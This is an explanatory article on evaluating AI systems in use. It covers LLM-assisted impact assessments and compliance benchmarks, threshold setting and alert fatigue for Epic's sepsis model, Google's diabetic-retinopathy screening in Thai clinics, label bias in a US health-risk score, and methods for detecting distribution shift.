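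For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 people, in teams with and without AI help. For a chatbot companion, the assisted teams produced 48% more benefits, risks and mitigations, and raters judged these better on most measures. For a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients, quality barely improved, but this result is weaker evidence because the raters worked in law or AI engineering rather than medicine. People's own risks tended to concern wider and longer-term effects, while the AI's suggestions were mostly about problems with the model's capabilities.

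In both studies, people could reject the suggestions, and some worried about relying on them too much. One workshop participant said that team members became less critical of the tool under time pressure, which is common before a product launch. One developer in the *Privy* study said that reports written by developers would never reach management, because nobody wants to get into trouble for admitting they missed something.

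Models do worse when they write the assessment alone. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the system descriptions from 73 privacy assessments by US federal agencies, then compared the risks they listed with those the agencies had published. The best model overall, GPT-5.4-mini, found 42% of the agencies' risks on average, and 44% of the risks it listed matched one of theirs. Some of the unmatched risks may have been real ones the agencies overlooked. The other four models were small, so the strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

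Which risks the models missed may matter more than how many they missed. Across all five models, they missed about 31% of security risks, such as unauthorised access, but 91% of barriers that stop people from seeing, correcting or challenging information about themselves. The models were therefore weakest at identifying what happens to a person after the system makes a mistake, which is a large part of the error cost.

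Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, found similar gaps when they had five models draft the data protection assessment that European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The models drafted an assessment for the same scenario 20 times under each of four sets of instructions. The drafts always identified some risks, but often omitted people's data rights, limits on storage, or the risk that would remain after the planned fixes. They also varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means that every run included the same fields, GPT-4o scored 0.43 when it chose the sections itself and 0.77 when the instructions listed 21 required items. A detailed form therefore helps models as well as people, although a draft that includes every field can still be wrong about the product.

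A fixed questionnaire also has gaps. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined eight online tools that turn a user's answers into a report on the EU's AI law. All eight gave a risk level and listed obligations, but only four determined the user's role under the law, which affects the obligations that apply.

Judging finished paperwork seems easier to automate. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) had ten models score 120 excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the same law, on a scale of 1 to 5. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median legal expert on all but seven. Some models were too generous, including o3 mini, which scored higher than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and lower on under 2%. A language model had written the excerpts about fictional systems, so they could not be checked against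 a real product. In the group-chat example, a model could judge the team's form as well as any lawyer and still not detect that the feature uses location.

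## The Epic sepsis alert and the cost of errors

Researchers have published many figures on an alert that American hospitals use to catch sepsis, whereas Microsoft and Meta publish few on how often their reviews miss a fault. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that searches each record for signs of sepsis and produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital has chosen.

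A patient can die if the alert misses a case of sepsis. A false alarm takes up a nurse's or doctor's time and sometimes leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Choosing the alert threshold therefore means judging how many false alarms the hospital will accept to catch one more case, even if nobody has written that judgement down.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

By June 2021, Epic had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. That month, University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the model's first independent validation, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552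 of those stays, a base rate of about 7%.

Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a model as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation and other data. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was correct 63% of the time, which is a common misreading of the AUC. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, and a hospital also needs to know how the model performs at the threshold it uses.

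At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it did not flag, was 83%. About 12% of its alerts were correct.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practice varies between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones that federal health agencies use. Singh thought Epic had measured something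 less useful to a hospital, but he did not think it had made a mistake in its analysis.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

The rule for setting a threshold comes from comparing two expected costs. Suppose a patient has probability p of sepsis, a false positive costs C_FP, and a false negative costs C_FN.

If the hospital flags the patient, it loses C_FP when the patient turns out not to have sepsis, which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the hospital stays silent, it loses C_FN when the patient does have sepsis, so the expected cost of silence is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

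(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and rearranging this gives the rule: flag when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag anyone whose probability of sepsis is above 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule that also accounts for the downsides of correct decisions, such as the time a doctor spends on a correct flag.

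The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one error is relative to the other. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which implies that missing a dangerous cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

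The formula assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate, that each kind of error costs the same for every patient, and that one alert doesn't affect how staff respond to the next. Most importantly, it assumes that an alert prevents the harm. C_FN is the loss from not sending an alert, which equals the full harm of untreated sepsis only if an alert would have prevented all of it. Suppose an alert prevents a quarter of the harm, because some patients are already too ill and others would have been treated anyway. A missed case then counts as much as 4.75 false alarms instead of 19, and the threshold rises from 5% to about 17%.

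Vickers and colleagues make the same point with a drug that prevents heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with at least a 10% risk should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

The evidence that sepsis alerts avert harm is encouraging but indirect. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various alert systems and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert. Hospitals that introduce an alert may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the alert may not account for the whole reduction. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* cited a study by the MetroHealth hospital system and Case Western Reserve University as evidence that Epic's own alert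 improved care. But another study found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the Epic alert. Clinicians who tested the alert in a randomised comparison of about 600 patients argue in AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* that process and people matter more than the quality of the tool.

### The alert per 1,000 admissions

At the rates in the Michigan data, 70 of every 1,000 admitted patients (7%) develop sepsis. The alert has a sensitivity of 33%, so it catches about 23 of them and misses about 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, or about 158.

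That is about seven false alarms for each case caught. The system is better than no alert only if catching one case is worth at least seven false alarms. Many people would say it is, because the patient's life may be at stake.

Vickers and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with intervening on everyone. If staff checked all 1,000 patients for sepsis, they would find 47 more cases than the alert does but make 772 more unnecessary checks, or about 16 for each extra case. A hospital that valued a catch at more than 16 false alarms would do better to check everyone, or at least to lower the threshold. At the setting Michigan used, the alert is better than checking everyone or checking no one only for a hospital that values a catch at between about 7 and 16 false alarms.

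The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table keeps the model's sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only how common sepsis is.

| Base rate | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 13 | 167 | 25 |
| 7% | 23 | 47 | 158 | 7 |
| 14% | 46 | 94 | 146 | 3 |

A hospital where sepsis is rare could justify the same alert only if it considered catching one case worth at least 25 false alarms. Elkan derives a formula for correcting a model's probabilities when the base rate changes, but it applies only if the model's inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals among patients with sepsis, and also among patients without it.

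Real hospitals do not meet that condition. A study of nine hospitals found that Epic's model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar pattern between age groups when they tested a later version of the model at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet only 14% of alerts about the older patients were correct, against 23% for the younger ones, whereas the table implies that the older group's share should have been far higher. Older patients without sepsis often look ill enough to set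 off the alert, which is rare among healthy young people.

### Patients whom doctors had already noticed

The calculation so far counts every patient with sepsis whom the alert flagged as a catch, although the doctor often already knows about the sepsis. The Michigan researchers found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. If only those patients count as catches, there were about 33 false alarms per catch instead of 7.

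In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined this problem in 77,582 hospital stays at the same health system. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. For the last calculation, they kept only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis and before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids or either of two blood tests that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

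| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The base rate was 4.9%, so by the last measure the hospital would have been right about as often if it had chosen patients at random. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that the model picked up signs of the clinicians' own suspicion. For example, an order for a blood culture would raise the score and trigger an alert about something the doctor already suspected when ordering the test.

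Part of the fall must come from scarce data, because the record contains less information for any model to use early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, which supports Wiens's suspicion. But doctors may order a blood test without seriously suspecting sepsis, in which case an alert soon afterwards could still be useful.

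The three rows give very different measures of the model's accuracy, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. Only the last comes close to measuring what a hospital buys an early warning system for.

### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms start to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. The assumption that one alert has no effect on the next is therefore false.

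Suppose nurses and doctors at the hospital with 1,000 admissions become tired of the alerts and act on only half of them. They now catch about 12 cases instead of 23, but all 158 false alarms still interrupt them. That is about 14 false alarms for each case caught, twice as many as before, although the model hasn't changed. Staff may also start to ignore alarms from other equipment. A hospital that lowers its alert threshold to catch more cases could therefore catch fewer, because the extra alerts may lead staff to ignore more of them.

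Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that staff might find an alert worthwhile if about 60% of its warnings were correct. No version of Epic's model has come near that level in an outside test. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends tracking how often staff override an alert, because a high rate can reveal alert fatigue well before patients are measurably harmed.

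Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it goes off. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on the later version of the model, judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They explain that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute that follows blocks a later alert that would have come in time to help.

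The burden of alerts can grow quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the number of alerts three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 patient with the number three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and held 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

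The model may not have become less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker, so some increase in alerts was appropriate, and the researchers did not measure how many alerts were correct. But staff had less time to deal with each alert, so a false alarm probably did more harm than it had in February. A sensible threshold chosen in 2019 could be wrong in April 2020 even if the model's error rates had stayed the same. Michigan learned about the increase from its nurses, but a daily count of alerts would also have shown it.

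### Who decides what an error costs

At Michigan Medicine, the hospital operations committee chose a threshold of 6 from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. If the score were an accurate percentage, this choice would mean that the committee treated a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 5 would mean 19 times as bad, and a threshold of 8 about 12 times. But the 2021 study found that the scores matched patients' actual risk poorly, so nobody could infer from the threshold how the committee weighed missed cases against false alarms.

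Epic disputed the choice of threshold. A spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. In Epic's view, a threshold as low as Michigan's would suit a specialist emergency team that prefers to check many patients, while the doctors and nurses looking after a ward would need a higher one.

Epic was right that the harm from a false alarm depends on who receives it. An unnecessary check disrupts a team dedicated to finding deteriorating patients less than it disrupts a nurse who is giving another patient medicine. But raising the threshold to reduce false alarms would have made the alert miss more cases of sepsis, and it was already missing two thirds of them. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, and a model with an AUC of 0.63 separates patients with and without sepsis too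 poorly for any threshold to keep both low.

The people affected by the model's errors were not the ones arguing about them. A patient with undetected sepsis may die. A patient who sets off a false alarm may receive unnecessary antibiotics, and Kamran and colleagues point out that attention to such patients can delay care for someone with sepsis whom the model did not flag. The alerts also interrupt nurses. Federal quality measures reward hospitals for treating sepsis early, which could make a low alert threshold attractive to managers even when it does little for patients.

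Vickers and colleagues let the threshold vary between patients. In their example, a man with young children may want a biopsy at a risk that an older man who dislikes invasive procedures would tolerate. A hospital alert cannot easily work that way, because its threshold is applied before anyone has spoken to the patient. A committee has to choose on behalf of everybody, which is a good reason to include nurses and patients and to record the ratio they settle on.

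Researchers can make the same choice without noticing. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, reported results for the later version of Epic's model at several thresholds, including one that balanced sensitivity against specificity. Giving the two equal weight treats one detection of sepsis as worth about 33 false alarms. Sepsis occurred in only 2.9% of their cases, so one percentage point of specificity covered about 33 times as many patients as one point of sensitivity. A hospital might well accept that ratio, but it should know it is doing so when it adopts the threshold.

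### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company told Becker's that it had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new model uses a different statistical method and an international definition of sepsis in place of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version's AUC was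 still 0.80 to 0.90. The 2021 result is therefore a poor guide to the model that Epic now offers.

To compare the four systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Base rate | Threshold score | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
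| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The threshold needed for the same sensitivity varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get a very different alert. In Michigan's row, specificity was 83%, the same as in 2021, while sensitivity had risen from 33% to 60%. The share of correct alerts had barely moved, from 12% to 13%, because the base rate was lower. Under the new definition, and with some patients left out, only 4.1% of visits involved sepsis, down from 7%. At the old base rate, the same performance would have produced about four false alarms per case caught instead of nearly seven.

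On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no result from a routine blood count, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded 30% of patients with sepsis at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed cases, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there.

Other recent tests had similar results. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two others. At the balanced threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before doctors had ordered a lactate test, one of the two blood tests in the 2024 study,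 so the new model may still depend partly on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local training and found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once. When they counted each prediction separately, which is closer to what staff experience during a shift, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

In April 2026 TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported a meta-analysis that put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the pooled studies had tested first-generation models. That is a fair objection, but by Epic's count more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one in live care.

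## Two medical tools whose training data did not fit their use

Epic's sepsis model worked better in some hospitals than in others, partly because their patients differed. The standard advice is to train and test a system on data that resemble its intended use. Two other medical tools show that this can be hard to do and may not be enough. Google trained an eye-screening system on good photographs, but busy clinics in Thailand gave it poor ones. American health systems used a risk score to find the patients who most needed help. Its developer had data on the right kind of patients but had trained the score to predict how much their care would cost.

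### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The reply could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's system could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

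The system had already done well on stored photographs from the Thai screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) found that it caught 97% of the images showing disease serious enough for a referral, while the programme's graders caught 73%. It wrongly flagged about 4% of the other images, compared with 2% for the graders. But the researchers had first set aside 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because a grader or the system had judged them too poor to read. They acknowledged that this may have made the system look better than it was.

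Clinics can't set their patients aside in the same way. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics. They visited regularly over eight months, watching screenings and interviewing the nurses, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy. Observation and interviews are good ways to learn how a tool goes wrong, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

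The main problem was image quality. Google had designed the system to reject any image below a certain standard, because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) gives a range of 8% to 39% for the Thai trial, which suggests that conditions varied widely.

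Slow internet also caused delays, since each image had to reach Google's servers before the system could read it. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in its first two hours.

### What a rejected photograph costs

A rejected photograph is neither a false positive nor a false negative, so it doesn't appear in the usual accuracy figures. But under the original rules, the patient then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thais with diabetes live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually work, so this could cost a patient a day's wages. Before the tool was introduced, the patient would have waited weeks for an answer but might not have had to travel.

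An invented group of 1,000 patients illustrates how large this problem can be. In this group, 120 patients have disease that needs a specialist. The system rejects the pictures of 210 patients, among whom disease is as common as in the rest. Among the other 790, it catches 97% of the patients with disease and wrongly flags 4% of those without it.

| Reason for the referral | Patients sent | Patients who needed to go |
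|---|---|---|
| The system rejected the picture | 210 | 25 |
| The system reported disease | 120 | 92 |

Of the 213 unnecessary journeys, 185 come from rejected pictures. If Google halved the false positive rate, it would spare 14 people a journey, whereas halving the rejections would spare about 90.

The standard for rejecting a picture is another threshold. With a stricter standard, the system is more accurate on the pictures it accepts, but more people have to make long journeys. Google's developers could measure accuracy in a laboratory, but they needed to know about the clinics and roads to judge how much of a burden the journeys would be.

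In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patients' records, and patients were no longer referred automatically. This spared some patients the journey, the missed work and the worry, but used some of the specialist time that the system was supposed to save.

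Training on worse photographs would have solved only part of the problem. When the system and a Thai grader disagreed about whether an image was readable, independent specialists agreed with the system about 71% of the time in the sample that Ruamviboonsuk's team checked. Many of the rejected pictures were too poor to use. More varied training data can teach a system to cope with a slightly dark image, but it can't restore a blood vessel that the camera failed to capture. A darker room or a better camera would do more for patients whose pictures were unusable.

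Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) reported a live trial of the Thai system in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system screened 7,651 patients at nine sites and caught 91% of sight-threatening cases. The retinal specialists who checked the same images caught 85%, with almost the same rate of false positives. Nurses could also refer some patients at once who would otherwise have waited weeks. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*, which proposes a way to decide whether to launch medical AI, is therefore harsher than the evidence supports when it treats the system as a "no-go" case that reduced the quality of care.

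But accuracy doesn't show that patients benefited. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary on the trial, called benefits such as better attendance at follow-up appointments "implied but unproven". The trial also referred 31.5% of its patients, for poor images and weak eyesight as well as for disease, and a country with few specialists may struggle to see that many.

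### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

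The researchers had unusually good access to data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They could compare each patient's score with the data behind it and with what later happened to the patient. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

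Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. At any given score, their blood pressure was also worse, and their blood tests showed more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

The developer had not given the model any information about race. The gap came from the label, because the score was supposed to find people with great health needs but the developer had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

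Spending is a poor measure of need when some people get less care for the same illness. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the gap, including transport, time off work, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. If two patients have the same four illnesses and one sees a doctor half as often, an accurate prediction of costs will put that patient lower on the list.

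The choice of costs was understandable. The programmes aim partly to save money, insurers already record every bill, and sicker people generally cost more. A professional body for actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind on how well they predicted costs.

### The same patients with three different labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same patients, inputs and training method and changing only the label. They tested each model on patients left out of the training data and looked at who scored in the top 3%.

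| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a programme that has to pay for itself. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation rather than a model's ranking. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

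The experiment also shows how a sample can match the population and still carry the wrong label. Suppose the developer had trained the score on every patient at the hospital. The mix of ages, races and illnesses would be exactly right, and a reviewer could correctly call the data representative. The model would still learn to rate Black patients as needing less help than equally sick White patients, because the hospital spent less on them. If the developer added more Black patients to the data, the model would only learn this pattern more precisely.

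The hospital's doctors did little to correct the list. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random among those with similar scores. The difference is small enough to be chance. Having doctors make the final decision therefore gave little protection against a bad label.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Data can fail to fit a use in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. Here x stands for the inputs, such as a photograph or a patient's insurance claims, and y stands for the outcome of interest.

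| Mismatch | What differs | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(x), how often each kind of input occurs | Darker and blurrier photographs in Thai clinics | Better equipment, more varied training data |
| Mix of cases | P(y), how common the outcome is | Eye disease is more common in some regions than in others | A new threshold or recalibrated scores |
| Link between inputs and outcome | P(y given x), what an input implies about the outcome | The same medical bills imply more illness in a Black patient | A new label, or retraining on recent outcomes |

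Statisticians often call these covariate shift, prior shift (or label shift) and concept shift. Strictly, the risk score is a special case of concept shift. The recorded outcome differed from the intended one from the beginning, so the score could fail even if nothing changed between training and use.

The mix of cases can vary widely even within one country. In the Thai test on stored photographs, the share of images with disease serious enough to refer ranged from about 6% in one health region to 32% in another. As with the sepsis alert, this difference alone changes the share of flags that are correct. If the system caught 97% of the images with such disease and wrongly flagged 4% of the others in both regions, about 60% of its referrals would be correct in the first region and 92% in the second.

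A difference in patients can also be mistaken for a difference in equipment. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system in Tamil Nadu rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones. About a third of the patients were over 60. In a clinic where 60% were that old, the same rates would raise overall rejections from 21% to about 25%. The clinic's manager might blame the camera, but the increase would come from having more older patients, whose lenses tend to be cloudier and whose pupils widen less easily.

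### Checking results for each group

The simplest check is to list the groups and conditions that matter for the intended use and count the examples of each in the data. The team then calculates a separate error rate for each. In the Indian data, a single rejection rate of 21% would have hidden the gap between older and younger patients. The rate was also slightly higher for men (22.2%) than for women (19.5%).

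The number of people with the disease usually matters more than the number tested, and it can be much smaller. Brant and colleagues had 4,537 images, but only 146 showed severe disease. If a group made up a tenth of those 146, it would have about 15 cases. A system that caught all 15 could still miss as many as 18% of such cases in the long run, so finding no missed cases in a small group is only weak evidence that the system works well for that group.

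Solving this problem takes a very large sample. Retinal Physician describes a recent test in England of eight commercial eye-screening systems on 201,438 visits. Researchers designed the test to measure how well the systems detected rare but dangerous disease in each ethnic group. The sample included 1,978 visits by patients with the most advanced form. Each system's results usually differed by less than 2% between groups.

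Error rates also depend on the label used to define an error. The risk score would have passed a test that compared Black and White patients on next year's costs, and it failed only when Obermeyer's team compared the scores with how ill the patients were. A subgroup test therefore needs an outcome that the developer did not use for training, such as blood pressure or the number of active conditions. Someone who knows what the tool is for has to find that outcome.

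### Comparing training data with live data

A team can't calculate error rates for subgroups until it knows the outcomes, which may take months. In the meantime, it can at least check whether the inputs have changed.

One method is to train a second model to tell the two sets of data apart. The team takes, say, 2,000 training photographs and 2,000 recent ones from the clinics, labels each by origin, trains a classifier on half of them to predict the origin, and tests it on the other half. An AUC close to 0.5 means that the classifier has found no difference. If the AUC is 0.9, the team can look at which features the classifier used to distinguish the clinics' pictures.

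The classifier may be detecting a trivial difference. If the clinics' cameras print the date in a corner, it could separate the two sets almost perfectly even though the eye-screening system ignores the date and works as well as before. A high AUC is therefore only a reason to investigate. A low AUC doesn't rule out a problem, because the classifier uses only the inputs and can't detect a wrong label. If the risk score's developer had run this test on two random halves of the hospital's own patients, the AUC would have been about 0.5 despite the wrong label.

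Another common tool is the population stability index, which boils a change in one quantity down to a single number. The team divides the quantity into categories and finds the share of cases in each, in the training data and in live use. For each category it calculates

(live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share)

and adds up the results. Identical shares give zero.

Suppose 5% of the photographs in the training data were poor, and 21% of those in the clinics are. There are two categories:

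- Poor images: (0.21 − 0.05) × ln(0.21 ÷ 0.05) = 0.16 × 1.435 = 0.230
- Good images: (0.79 − 0.95) × ln(0.79 ÷ 0.95) = −0.16 × −0.184 = 0.030

The total is about 0.26. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 indicates little change and an index above 0.25 indicates a large change, so this result would set off most alarms.

The index leaves out most of what the clinic needs to know. It would also be 0.26 if the share of poor images had fallen from 21% to 5%, which would be an improvement. The clinic can't tell from it whether the system misreads the poor images or safely rejects them, whether they belong mostly to older patients, or how far those patients would have to travel. A team that tracked patients' ages but not image brightness could have recorded an index near zero in all 11 clinics.

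The usual cut-offs can also miss changes in how often rare conditions appear. If an eye condition appeared in 0.1% of the training images but 2% of live ones, it would be 20 times as common, yet the index would be only about 0.06. A team that relied on the cut-offs would do nothing, even if the system got every image showing the condition wrong.

### How often developers and hospitals test on local data

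The most direct check is to run a tool on local cases and compare its answers with those of experts, as the University of Michigan did for the sepsis alert. Published tests of this kind are still uncommon in eye screening, even though many products are approved. According to Retinal Physician, work for the UK's National Screening Committee found that most commercial systems lacked both comparative accuracy data from diverse populations and prospective studies of their use. US regulators cleared the first eye AI device in 2018, but Brant and colleagues believed that their 2025 report was the first large study of how any approved eye AI performed after deployment.

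Hospitals may run checks that they never publish, so the true rate of local testing could be higher. Other hospitals can't learn from unpublished checks, though, and independent tests suggest that the results would be useful to them. On images from nearly 24,000 American veterans, seven algorithms had sensitivities from 51% to 86%. In the English test, the eight systems, all with European approval, wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits by people with no visible disease. If used across England, the best system would remove about 77% of visits from the human graders' workload, and the worst would remove 26%.

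Some developers now make local testing part of a launch. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a study in which researchers connected a system for reading mammograms to screening sites, watched for distribution shift, and tracked how many women the system would call back for more tests. They adjusted its threshold during the study to suit local conditions. Adjusting the threshold works well when the mix of cases differs, but it can't correct poor images or bad labels.

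### What happened to the two tools

Google and its partners have since expanded their use of the eye-screening system, which had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu by 2025. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random from all those the system had processed and sent them to American eye doctors for grading. Because the sample was random, it also covered patients whom the system had cleared. The report on this grading covers images from 45 sites between 2019 and 2023.

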